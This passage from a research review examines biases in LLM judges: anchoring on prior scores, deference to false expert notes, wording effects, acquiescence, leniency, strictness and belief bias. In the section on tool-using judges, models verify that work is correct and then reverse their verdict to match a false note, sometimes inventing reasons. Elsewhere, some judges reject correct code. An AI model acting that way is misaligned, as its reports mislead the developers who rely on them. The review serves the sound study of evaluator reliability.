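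Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on the same summarization task. Telling the judge to analyze each criterion step by step before grading increased the drop caused by the metadata from 0.43 to 0.63 points and used 18% more tokens. The other remedy was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. With this warning, GPT-4.1's grades no longer depended on how low the earlier score was (the slope fell to about zero), but they were still 0.46 points lower when an earlier score was present.

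The warning raised the average grade for prompts with an earlier score from 3.82 to 4.04, which is back above the pass mark. But it also raised the average grade for prompts without metadata, from 4.25 to 4.50, so the gap between the two stayed about the same. Without that second comparison, the warning would have seemed more effective. This result is for one judge and one text, so a warning might still work elsewhere.

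### Wrong labels in a compliance system

The warning worked better on a second task, which used 441 messages from a company's system for checking marketing campaigns. People had labeled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. The system's original classifier, a small Llama model, had labeled 222 wrongly and 219 correctly.

GPT-4.1 first judged the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabeled. It labeled 48 of them (21.6%) correctly when it saw no earlier label, and 25 (11.3%) when the prompt contained the classifier's wrong one. Showing the earlier label reduced corrections by 48%. With the revision note alone, GPT-4.1 labeled 51 messages correctly, so the note did not cause the drop.

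For the 219 messages the classifier had labeled correctly, the experimenters picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the false label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 messages it had labeled correctly without the false verdict. Some of its other errors may be ordinary variation between runs, but its agreement with the false label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

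With the warning, accuracy on these 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained a false label. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy to 68.0% even without a false label, and to 62.6% with one. Both instructions helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors, but a wrong label in the prompt still removed some of that gain.

### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge that only reads a text has to rely on its impression, which may be easy to influence. Some newer judges get the full record of what another model did on a task, along with tools to run code, query a database or open files, so they can often find out whether the task was actually completed. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this access protects judges from being swayed by a false verdict in the prompt.

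The four judges assessed about 980 completed tasks from five datasets, covering database changes, file organization, web research, terminal work and software fixes. An automatic checker determined whether each task had succeeded. Each judge first assessed every task three times, and its majority verdict counted. It then assessed every task three more times with an added note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident conclusion. This conclusion always contradicted the judge's majority verdict, so it was false whenever the judge had been right.

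| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy, no note | Accuracy, false notes only | Accuracy, all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate with false notes. The last column also counts cases where the note changed a wrong verdict to a correct one. For Sonnet 4.6, these corrections offset the new errors, but the other three judges still lost accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 may look more robust than it is, because it had done the terminal and software tasks itself and might favor its own work. On the other three datasets, false notes overturned 21% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, compared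 with 40% of Opus 4.7's.

Some of these flips are probably noise. A judge that gets a task right two times out of three has a 26% chance of reaching the wrong majority verdict in a new set of three runs, even without a note. This matters most for the weakest note in the study, in which someone says they only skimmed the work but think it might be incomplete. That note overturned 8% of correct verdicts overall, compared with 26% for the expert's note, and noise is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

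In one task, a model had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 records were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the false note, it ran similar queries and confirmed the same 200 records, but failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

Brown and colleagues call it over-trust when a judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to agree with the note. Three people independently classified 97 harmful flips, and by majority they put 73% in this category. In another 18%, the judge had stopped investigating too early, and in 9% it had invented a reason to change its verdict. More checking is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. For the two Claude judges, flips were somewhat more common in runs with more steps, although this may be because harder tasks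 take more steps and are also easier to get wrong.

On four of the five datasets, judges were also more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. On the database tasks, for instance, false notes overturned 61% of correct passes and 34% of correct failures. The exception was software fixes, where false notes overturned 21% of correct passes and 36% of correct failures. So the leniency that Jain and colleagues saw in judges of student feedback doesn't mean that judges will resist a push towards severity.

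Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording, using Sonnet 4.6 and a finer measure. The model marked which of seven or nine types of error a failed attempt contained, and the measure was the share of the remaining types that it added because of the note. A note attributed to a domain expert led it to add 80% of them. A note attributed to an earlier AI judge, the kind an automated pipeline would produce, had a smaller but still large effect, at 38%. Notes that asserted the errors led it to add 46–65%, compared with 22–24% for notes that only asked it to verify them.

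Of the four remedies, a one-line instruction not to defer to any stated verdict worked best. On Sonnet 4.6 it reduced harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues consider this a real loss, since about a third of the helpful flips across all judges came from better investigation. In one case, a judge had accepted a claim that a film was on a director's list of favorites because the web page was blocked. After a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film.

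### Judging a decision that is part of the question

Sometimes the earlier verdict can't be removed, because the judge has to assess it. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied judges of entity matching, the task of deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. In one example, two entries are called "The Fast and the Furious", but one is the 2001 film and the other is the whole series. A matching system correctly decided that they were different, but the judge gave this decision 3 out of 10.

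The experimenters kept the entries fixed and reversed the system's decision from "match" to "non-match" or vice versa. With a detailed prompt, the score changed by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge and dataset. The changes were largest for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three judges. A perfect judge would also change its score, because if "match" deserves a 10, then "non-match" deserves a 0. As Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge, the test shows that scores depend on the label but doesn't show that this dependence is a bias.

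The direction of the changes is more informative. A judge that relies on the evidence should lower its score whenever a correct decision becomes incorrect, whichever label that involves. A judge that follows the label should raise its score when the label becomes "match" and lower it when the label becomes "non-match". Ravideshik and Kejriwal estimate that an evidence-based judge's scores would move with the label in at most about half of the pairs. With the detailed prompt, the rate stayed within that limit in 12 of 15 conditions. The clearest exception was a dataset whose entries had nearly identical names. On that dataset, with a minimal prompt and one of the two matching systems, all three judges followed the label in 70% to 80% of pairs.

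Ravideshik and Kejriwal also report that judges could hardly tell correct decisions from incorrect ones when they saw the label. The chance that a correct decision got a higher score than an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. When judges had to say whether the entries matched without seeing the decision, the figure was 0.98 or higher for one of the matching systems, but close to 0.5 for the other when names were nearly identical. Hiding the decision changes the task as well as removing the label, so this comparison can't isolate the label's effect.

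The low figures themselves are also questionable. Half of the 500 decisions in each condition were "non-match" for randomly paired entries, and nearly all of those must have been correct. On one dataset, the system's matches were right about 81% of the time, so roughly 450 of the 500 decisions should have been correct, and a judge that accepts nearly everything would be right about 90% of the time. The reported figure for such a judge is 49%, which is what one would get by counting every match as correct and every non-match as incorrect. If that is what happened, a value below 0.5 only means that judges gave higher scores to "non-match" decisions, which were more likely to be correct.

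### Is an earlier score legitimate evidence?

Gigerenzer's objection applies here too, since an earlier score is often real evidence. The experiment with 20 texts partly answers it by assigning the earlier scores at random. The scores had no connection to the quality of the answers, so using them could only make a judge less accurate. But the prompt presented the score as a genuine evaluation, and a judge that trusted it might have been reasoning sensibly from false information. Kapetanovic and colleagues accept this point and claim only that the judgments weren't independent.

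On the summarization task, GPT-4.1's own average grade was 4.25 and the average anchor was 2.48. If GPT-4.1 took a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.27 on the anchor (taken from the slope), its average grade would be about 3.77. The actual average was 3.82. So on that task, GPT-4.1 behaved much like a judge that treats the earlier score as moderately good evidence. People who anchor on a number produce the same pattern, so this result can't distinguish anchoring from weighing evidence. With the warning, however, having any earlier score led to a fixed penalty. That looks more like a bias, because a judge weighing evidence should respond differently to an earlier score of 1.0 than to one of 3.9.

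A better test is to tell the model where the number came from. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this for estimates of quantities, presenting the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random number generator or as figures from a reliable source. When the numbers were described as random, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had small anchoring indices, although GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly. Qwen3 8B had an index of about 0.95, which means it almost copied the random numbers. That can't be justified as a reasonable use of evidence, but the result comes from one small model on a task other than judging.

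How much weight an anchor deserves also depends on what else the model knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that when a question asks about an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so using it as the estimate may be rational. A judge is rarely in that position, because it can read the answer it is scoring. The judge of the database task had even better evidence, because it had already run a query that established whether the 200 records were there.

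On the compliance messages, GPT-4.1 without an earlier label was right on 48 of the classifier's errors and 167 of its successes, or 215 of 441 messages (48.8%). The classifier was right on 49.7%. Its real labels therefore deserved about as much weight as GPT-4.1's, and a judge that ignored them would have lost useful information. The experiment couldn't show the benefit of using them because every earlier label in it was wrong.

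Even so, putting the earlier verdict in the judge's prompt is a poor way to use it. If the earlier verdict influences the new one, a developer who sees them agree will mistake them for two independent opinions. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt avoids this, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend doing so where the workflow allows it. The developer can still combine the two verdicts afterwards, weighting them based on how often each judge has been right.

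## How question wording changes an AI judge's verdict

A developer can leave earlier scores out of a judge's prompt but must include a question and choose its wording. A judge should accept the same answers whether the prompt uses "Is this answer correct?" or "Is this answer incorrect?", since either reply gives the same information. Survey researchers have known for decades that people often answer such pairs of questions inconsistently.

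### Acquiescence and three tendencies that resemble it

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, has an effect of around 10% in surveys. Respondents may see whoever wrote the questionnaire as an authority and find it impolite to disagree. Krosnick has argued that they may also be saving effort, because people who read a statement tend to look first for reasons to believe it, and some stop before they get to the reasons against it. A language model might acquire this tendency from text written by such people, or from training that rewards agreeable answers.

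A judge that says "yes" when asked whether a wrong answer is correct may be acquiescing. But it may also prefer the word "yes", have low standards, or react to the positive word "correct" in the question. Pairs of prompts about the same wrong answer can separate these:

| Tendency | Pair of prompts | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer incorrect?" | The judge agrees both times |
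| Preference for a word | "Is this answer correct?", with "yes" standing for correct in one prompt and "no" in the other | The judge uses the same word both times |
| Leniency | "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer incorrect?" | "Yes", then "no" |
| Sensitivity to positive or negative wording | "Decide whether this answer passes" and "Decide whether this answer fails", with the options "pass" and "fail" both times | The verdict changes |

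A judge that answers "yes" to both "correct?" and "incorrect?" could be acquiescing or could just be biased toward the word "yes". To distinguish the two, the experimenter also needs the prompt where "no" stands for correct. An acquiescent judge would answer "no" to that prompt, because "no" now expresses agreement. Leniency can only be detected over many items, because a single wrong acceptance can be an isolated error.

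Opposite questions are also a better test than loose paraphrases. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that a model may reasonably read two paraphrases differently, in which case its different answers aren't errors.

### Agreeing and disagreeing with the same statement

Braun gave five models nine tasks on legal documents, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each task had two possible answers, and Braun asked for them in five ways. For a contract clause, the questions were:

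- What kind of clause is this, valid or void?
- Is this clause valid?
- Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In English, all five models chose the first option ("valid" in this example) less often when the neutral question became a yes/no question. They said "no" to questions like "is this clause valid?" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option before. When Braun asked whether they disagreed, "no" meant accepting the statement, but four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option under the neutral question. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

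The comparison for the "disagree" question is doubtful, though. Answering "no" to that question means choosing the first option, so the rate of "no" answers should be compared with how often the model chose the first option under the neutral question. The table makes this comparison for the 3,394 English items. A consistent model would have the same number in each of the first three columns.

| Model | First option, neutral question | "Yes" to "do you agree?" | "No" to "do you disagree?" | "Yes" to both, at least |
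|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 1,390 | 26% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 734 | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,605 | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 269 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,476 | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 2,279 statements, and there were only 1,390 it didn't disagree with, so it must have both agreed and disagreed with at least 889, or 26%. By the same calculation, four of the five models said "yes" to opposite questions on at least a fifth of the items. In Polish, all five models did this on some items, including at least 7% for Gemma and at least 62% for Llama 3.3 70B. Survey researchers would call this acquiescence, although a preference for the word "yes" would produce the same pattern.

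All five models also chose the first option less often under both the "agree" and the "disagree" question than under the neutral one. A lean towards "no" can't explain this on its own, because moving away from the first option meant saying "no" to one question and "yes" to the other. The neutral question may have caused the difference, since it always listed the first option first, and a model that tends to pick whatever comes first would have chosen that option more often. Swapping the order of the options would have settled this.

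Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found a clearer tendency to agree. They gave three models a personality questionnaire with 50 statements and compared the answers with those of about a million people. Some statements describe a trait and others describe its opposite, so someone who gives "I am extraverted" a 4 out of 5 should give "I am introverted" about a 2. The measure of agreement is

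average score on ordinary statements − average of (6 − score) on opposite statements

In this example it is 4 − (6 − 2) = 0. A respondent who fully agreed with everything would get 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 got 0.6 and both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is unusual but still within the human range.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) found no consistent human-like pattern in how models reacted to rewording. They reworded 176 opinion poll questions that offered a choice between two views as yes/no questions. For example, one question asked whether the United States had become more united or more divided since the start of the pandemic. The new version began with "Wouldn't you agree" and mentioned only the first view. They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and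 GPT-3.5 generation, with 50 answers per question. Llama 2 base models generally changed their answers more than the versions trained with RLHF. But the RLHF versions reacted more strongly to typing errors and scrambled letters, which don't change people's survey answers, so they weren't more robust in general.

These three studies conflict less than they seem to. Sühr and colleagues tested whether models agree with both a statement and its opposite, and four of the five models in Braun's English data do. Braun's conclusion comes from a comparison with a neutral question, which can give a different result if the neutral question is itself biased. Tjuatja and colleagues also used a neutral question for comparison, but their rewording included "wouldn't you agree", which Braun criticizes because "yes" to a negative question can be ambiguous. The material probably matters too, because a contract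 clause gives a model some evidence, while a model has little reason to reject either "I am extraverted" or "I am introverted".

### Asking whether an answer is correct or incorrect

The most direct way to test whether wording affects an AI judge is to ask it opposite questions about the same outputs. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built symmetric positive and negative prompts to do this across four high-stakes evaluation tasks. Wording can also distort evaluations of the models themselves. *DeFrame* (2026) reports that a model's measured social bias depends substantially on how the question is framed.

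In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answer math, science, trivia and general knowledge questions and then judge their own answers in one word. The researchers ranked the answers by the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no", and measured how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.788 when the models were asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" and 0.665 when they were asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

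This drop seems to come from the models partly failing to apply the negation. A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain it, because that would raise or lower every answer's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.757 to 0.351, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if it often answered "is it correct?" when asked "is it incorrect?" The larger Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.898 on math under both questions.

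The final verdicts were even less consistent than the rankings. The two verdicts expressed the same judgment on 22% to 90% of the items, depending on the model and the dataset. On the rest, the model gave the same word in reply to both questions, so its verdicts contradicted each other. Qwen2.5 14B did this on about 21% of the trivia items, even though it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones almost equally well under both wordings (0.855 and 0.853). A change of wording can apparently move a judge's threshold without making it worse at separating good answers from bad ones.

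Jang and colleagues also kept the question positive and reversed the code for the answer. The ranking score fell to 0.617 when "no" stood for correct and to 0.593 when "false" did. Reversing the code made little difference with digits. The score was 0.794 when 1 stood for correct and 0.769 when 0 did. So the models could follow a reversed code, but had trouble using a negative word for a positive judgment.

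Models also had this problem when judging work that wasn't their own. With answers taken from the datasets, half of them correct, the score fell from 0.881 to 0.574 when the question was worded negatively. On judgments of whether a response was safe, it fell from 0.894 to 0.782. These models are fairly small and had to answer immediately. A stronger judge with room to reason might handle the negative question well, as Qwen2.5 14B mostly did.

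In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters on questions about law, finance and medicine. Each question named either the right answer or a wrong one, in a plain or a negated form. For a message about suing a company, a model might get "Is this a courts question?" or "This is not a courts question, correct?" Accuracy was mostly higher when the right answer was "yes", with exceptions among the Phi models. In a multiple-choice version, accuracy was 55% to 62% for a neutral question, 70% to 90% for questions that favored the right option, and 48% to 62% for questions that favored a wrong one.

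None of the nine models answered every yes/no version of any case correctly. This was a strict test, because each case had at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only 6% of cases. The average accuracy, between 52% and 61%, is more worrying. Always saying "yes" would have scored 50%, because every question came in a plain and a negated form with opposite right answers. Some of the errors may come from ambiguous wording, since "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean either that it is one or that it isn't.

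### Lenient and strict judges

Jain and colleagues found that their AI judges of student feedback were lenient, and they call this agreeableness. But they used only one question wording, so their data can't distinguish a tendency to agree from low standards. Their prompt also included a worked example with feedback labeled "valid", which may have encouraged the judges to accept more feedback.

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, and reviews 1,000 comments, of which 925 are valid. It accepts 888 valid comments and about 56 invalid ones, so it reports that 94.4% are valid, which is only about two points too high. Accepting most of the invalid comments barely affects this estimate because there are only 75 of them.

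Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, describe leniency with a simpler model. A judge reaches the right verdict with probability *P*c. Otherwise it guesses, and says "correct" with probability *P*+. If *h* is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and *f* is the share of bad ones, then

*h* = *P*c + (1 − *P*c) × *P*+

*f* = (1 − *P*c) × *P*+

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *P*c = *h* − *f*. A judge shrinks the gap between two models by this same factor. The leniency of the guesses is *P*+ = *f* / (1 − *P*c). A judge whose guesses lean neither way has *P*+ = 0.5.

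Thakur and colleagues estimated both values for judges that compared short trivia answers with reference answers. *P*+ was above 0.5 for seven of the eight judges they list, including GPT-4 Turbo (0.69) and Llama 2 70B (0.99). It was 0.19 for the eighth, JudgeLM 7B.

Some of this leniency is a disagreement about standards. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. Thakur and colleagues cite the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" to a question about the five Tudor monarchs. Under the human standard, this is wrong because it leaves out the numbers of the last three, but plenty of teachers would accept it. Accepting "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question is harder to defend, and Llama 2 70B did so for a significant share of questions. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge in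 this situation may grade the reference answer by mistake.

Judges can also be far too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty program for each of over 700 programming tasks and asked "Does the code meet the requirement?" The models couldn't run the code, and they rejected between 25% and 75% of the correct programs, depending on the model and the dataset. Accepting a program meant answering "yes", so neither acquiescence nor a preference for "yes" can have been the main influence on these verdicts.

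The table applies the model of Thakur and colleagues to all three studies. The GPT-4o rows come from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks.

| Judge | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | *P*c | *P*+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of student feedback, at the edge of the typical range | 96% | 75% | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo on trivia answers | 96% | 9% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o on code, verdict only | 74% | 2% | 0.71 | 0.09 |
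| GPT-4o on code, with explanation and fix | 27% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.00 |

How lenient AI judges are therefore varies between studies, possibly because of the material being judged. A short comment to a student can sound helpful even when it is wrong, while a program has many places where a judge might suspect a bug. Some rejections of correct programs may also be defensible, because a short task description can leave requirements unspecified.

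### What else the prompt asks for

The last two rows of the table show GPT-4o judging the same programs under two prompts. In the longer prompt, Jin and Chen told it to explain what was wrong and supply a corrected program if it answered "no". It then rejected 120 of the 164 correct programs, up from 43. It also stopped accepting faulty programs, but it had accepted only 4 before. The other four models also rejected more correct HumanEval programs under the longer prompt, though the increases were smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash (26% to 34%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (26% to 36%).

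A request for a fix suggests that there is something to fix, and this is a more likely cause than more careful reasoning, because the prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. Across all models and datasets, 48% of the explanations for rejecting correct code made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, and another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task.

With the usual correction for rates of zero, GPT-4o's criterion *c* rose from about 0.6 to 1.7, while its sensitivity *d'* fell from about 2.6 to 2.1. By this measure, GPT-4o mainly became stricter. The drop in *P*c from 0.71 to 0.27 looks much larger because *P*c depends on the threshold as well as on ability. A judge that rejects everything has a *P*c of 0, however much it could tell from the code. *P*c better shows how useful the verdicts are as they stand, while *d'* better shows whether a different threshold would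 help.

The answer scale can also change the verdict. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports that the same item got an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. Padolsey's explanation is that models have learned from sources such as star ratings that higher numbers are better, so they are less likely to give a high number to something bad. But on the letter scale, A stood for the most sexism, so the order of the scale may also have affected the scores.

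### Correcting for leniency

Using more judges has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same errors. In the study of student feedback, all 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments, and a majority vote caught only 19% of them. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. This caught 31% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The veto also improved estimates of a model's share of valid feedback. On the original data, where nearly 10% of the judgments were missing or unusable, the majority vote's estimates were off by up to 14.8 percentage points. Repairing the data reduced the largest error to 4.8 points, and using the minority veto on the repaired data reduced it to 2.8.

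The veto improves the estimate mainly because its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancel out. If 925 of 1,000 comments were valid, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52, for an estimate of 93.5%. If only 800 were valid, the same error rates would give an estimate of about 90%, ten points too high. So the veto works well for models about as good as the ones Jain and colleagues used to choose the threshold of four votes, but it could badly overrate a weaker model.

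The regression method doesn't depend on this kind of luck. The 14 judges each graded feedback from 14 models, which gives 196 acceptance rates. The method fits 42 numbers to these rates: the share of valid feedback for each model and two error rates for each judge. Acceptance rates alone aren't enough to determine these numbers, because good models with strict judges can produce much the same acceptance rates as worse models with lenient judges. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback, the method did about as well as the best vote, and with labels for five models, the largest error fell to 1.2 points. Annotating feedback from five models took an estimated 200 hours of human work.

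The error rates also apply only to the prompt used to measure them. Suppose a developer measures GPT-4o's error rates on code with the verdict-only prompt, then adds a request for explanations and fixes. If half of the programs in the next batch are correct, GPT-4o will accept about 13% of the batch. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 15% correct programs instead of 50%, so the developer would need to measure the error rates again after changing the prompt.

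## Belief bias when AI judges grade arguments

An AI judge grading an argument will usually have some idea of whether the conclusion is true, and no wording of the prompt can remove that knowledge. This can lead to belief bias, in which the judge takes a believable conclusion as a sign of a valid argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion if a premise is false, and an invalid argument can happen to have a true one.

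### Logic and belief in four kinds of argument

The standard experiment comes from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). It used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one valid example, no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the argument valid but makes the conclusion unbelievable, since it now states that some cigarettes are not addictive. To make invalid arguments, the experimenters kept the premises and swapped the two terms in the conclusion. This gave four kinds of argument, covering every combination of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable.

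The students read short passages containing the premises. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often they accepted each kind of argument in three experiments.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
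| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

For the first experiment, the effects in percentage points are:

- Logic: (92 + 46)/2 − (92 + 8)/2 = 19
- Belief: (92 + 92)/2 − (46 + 8)/2 = 65
- Interaction: (92 − 92) − (46 − 8) = −38

Belief had more than three times the effect of logic. The negative interaction means that validity made less difference when the conclusion was believable. Students accepted 92% of these arguments whether or not they were valid. In the second and third experiments, belief still had a larger effect (39 and 50 points) than logic (about 35 points in both).

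The bias also appeared in a group that saw only the premises and the conclusion, so it didn't come from the passages. It persisted in the third experiment even though the instructions stressed accepting a conclusion only if it followed logically. Reasoning from the premises helped. Among students who thought aloud, those who started from the premises accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion.

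### Does belief change reasoning or only the threshold?

Many psychologists took the interaction as evidence that people reason better about conclusions they doubt. Perhaps people accept a conclusion they believe without checking the argument, and look for flaws only when they doubt the conclusion. Evans and colleagues considered this explanation but thought others fit better. For example, people may not fully understand that a conclusion has to follow necessarily from the premises, so they rely on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion.

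All of these explanations assume that a difference in percentage points is a good measure of reasoning. But that difference also depends on the starting rate, so a believable conclusion could shrink the gap between valid and invalid arguments even if people could still tell them apart just as well. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued this in 2010, using confidence ratings as well as verdicts.

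Rotello and Heit (2014) give the acceptance rates from one of those experiments in *The neural correlates of belief bias*. People accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 68% and 32% with unbelievable ones. In signal detection terms, nearly all of the change is in the criterion (*c*), the threshold for accepting an argument, which is about −0.68 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones. Sensitivity (*d'*) is similar, at about 0.80 and 0.94. The interaction in the raw acceptance rates, (86 − 61) − (68 − 32) = −11 points, makes the change look like worse reasoning about believable conclusions.

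The 1983 results fit this account less well. By the same calculation, *d'* in the second experiment was about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, and in the third it was 0.9 and 1.6. Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen also disputed the account in 2011, arguing that another model fit the data better and that belief bias is more than a shift in how readily people accept conclusions.

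The best evidence comes from *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen, Dube and colleagues, 2018), a reanalysis of 22 studies in which 993 people rated their confidence. Average sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with almost completely overlapping intervals. So believability doesn't seem to change sensitivity in general, though it may for some people, depending on their reasoning ability.

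This doesn't prove that people lower their threshold. A believable conclusion might instead make every argument, valid or not, seem stronger by the same amount, which would produce exactly the same answers. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) uses a more elaborate signal detection model to argue for the threshold explanation.

For an AI judge, the main question is whether a conclusion's believability changes sensitivity, the judge's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. If it doesn't, a developer can deal with much of the bias by comparing arguments only with others whose conclusions are about equally believable. If a believable conclusion makes the judge less sensitive, no choice of threshold will fix that.

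### Syllogisms given to language models

Early work on belief bias in language models tested systems that are now old. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote new syllogisms for *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* and gave them to people and to models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and all of the models were more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer. People, GPT-3.5 and two of the PaLM 2 models also showed the interaction reported in 1983, in which logic affects answers more when the conclusion is unbelievable, but Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 did not.

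*Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (Ando, Morishita and colleagues, 2023) adapted a Japanese test of human reasoning into 375 problems in Japanese and English. The models tested had more trouble with problems that conflict with common beliefs, such as a valid argument that some humans are tomatoes. But a problem went into this category if any of its sentences, even a premise, was unbelievable. One has the absurd premise that all animals are robots and the sensible conclusion that no canine is a robot. Errors on such problems could come from the premises as well as the conclusion, so they aren't a clean measure of belief bias. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) follows up with a much larger set of Japanese syllogisms that conflict with common beliefs.

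More recent tests usually separate validity from believability. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) labels every syllogism for both and reports belief bias in most of the models it covers. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They gave detailed results on 384 syllogisms for Qwen2.5 32B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Each model judged the arguments either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the models accepted them.

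| Model | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, immediate | 100% | 61% | 33% | 2% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 99% | 93% | 13% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B, immediate | 97% | 61% | 9% | 3% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 14B, step by step | 95% | 93% | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias in Qwen2.5 and nearly all of it in Qwen3. It also lowered the content effect across the ten models as a whole. All ten were instruction-tuned, so the results can't show whether tuning caused the bias.

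The content effect is the average gain in accuracy when belief agrees with logic. Rotello and Heit showed with simple algebra that this kind of accuracy difference is really a difference in acceptance rates. If *V* and *I* are the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments, then

content effect = (*V* believable + *I* believable)/2 − (*V* unbelievable + *I* unbelievable)/2

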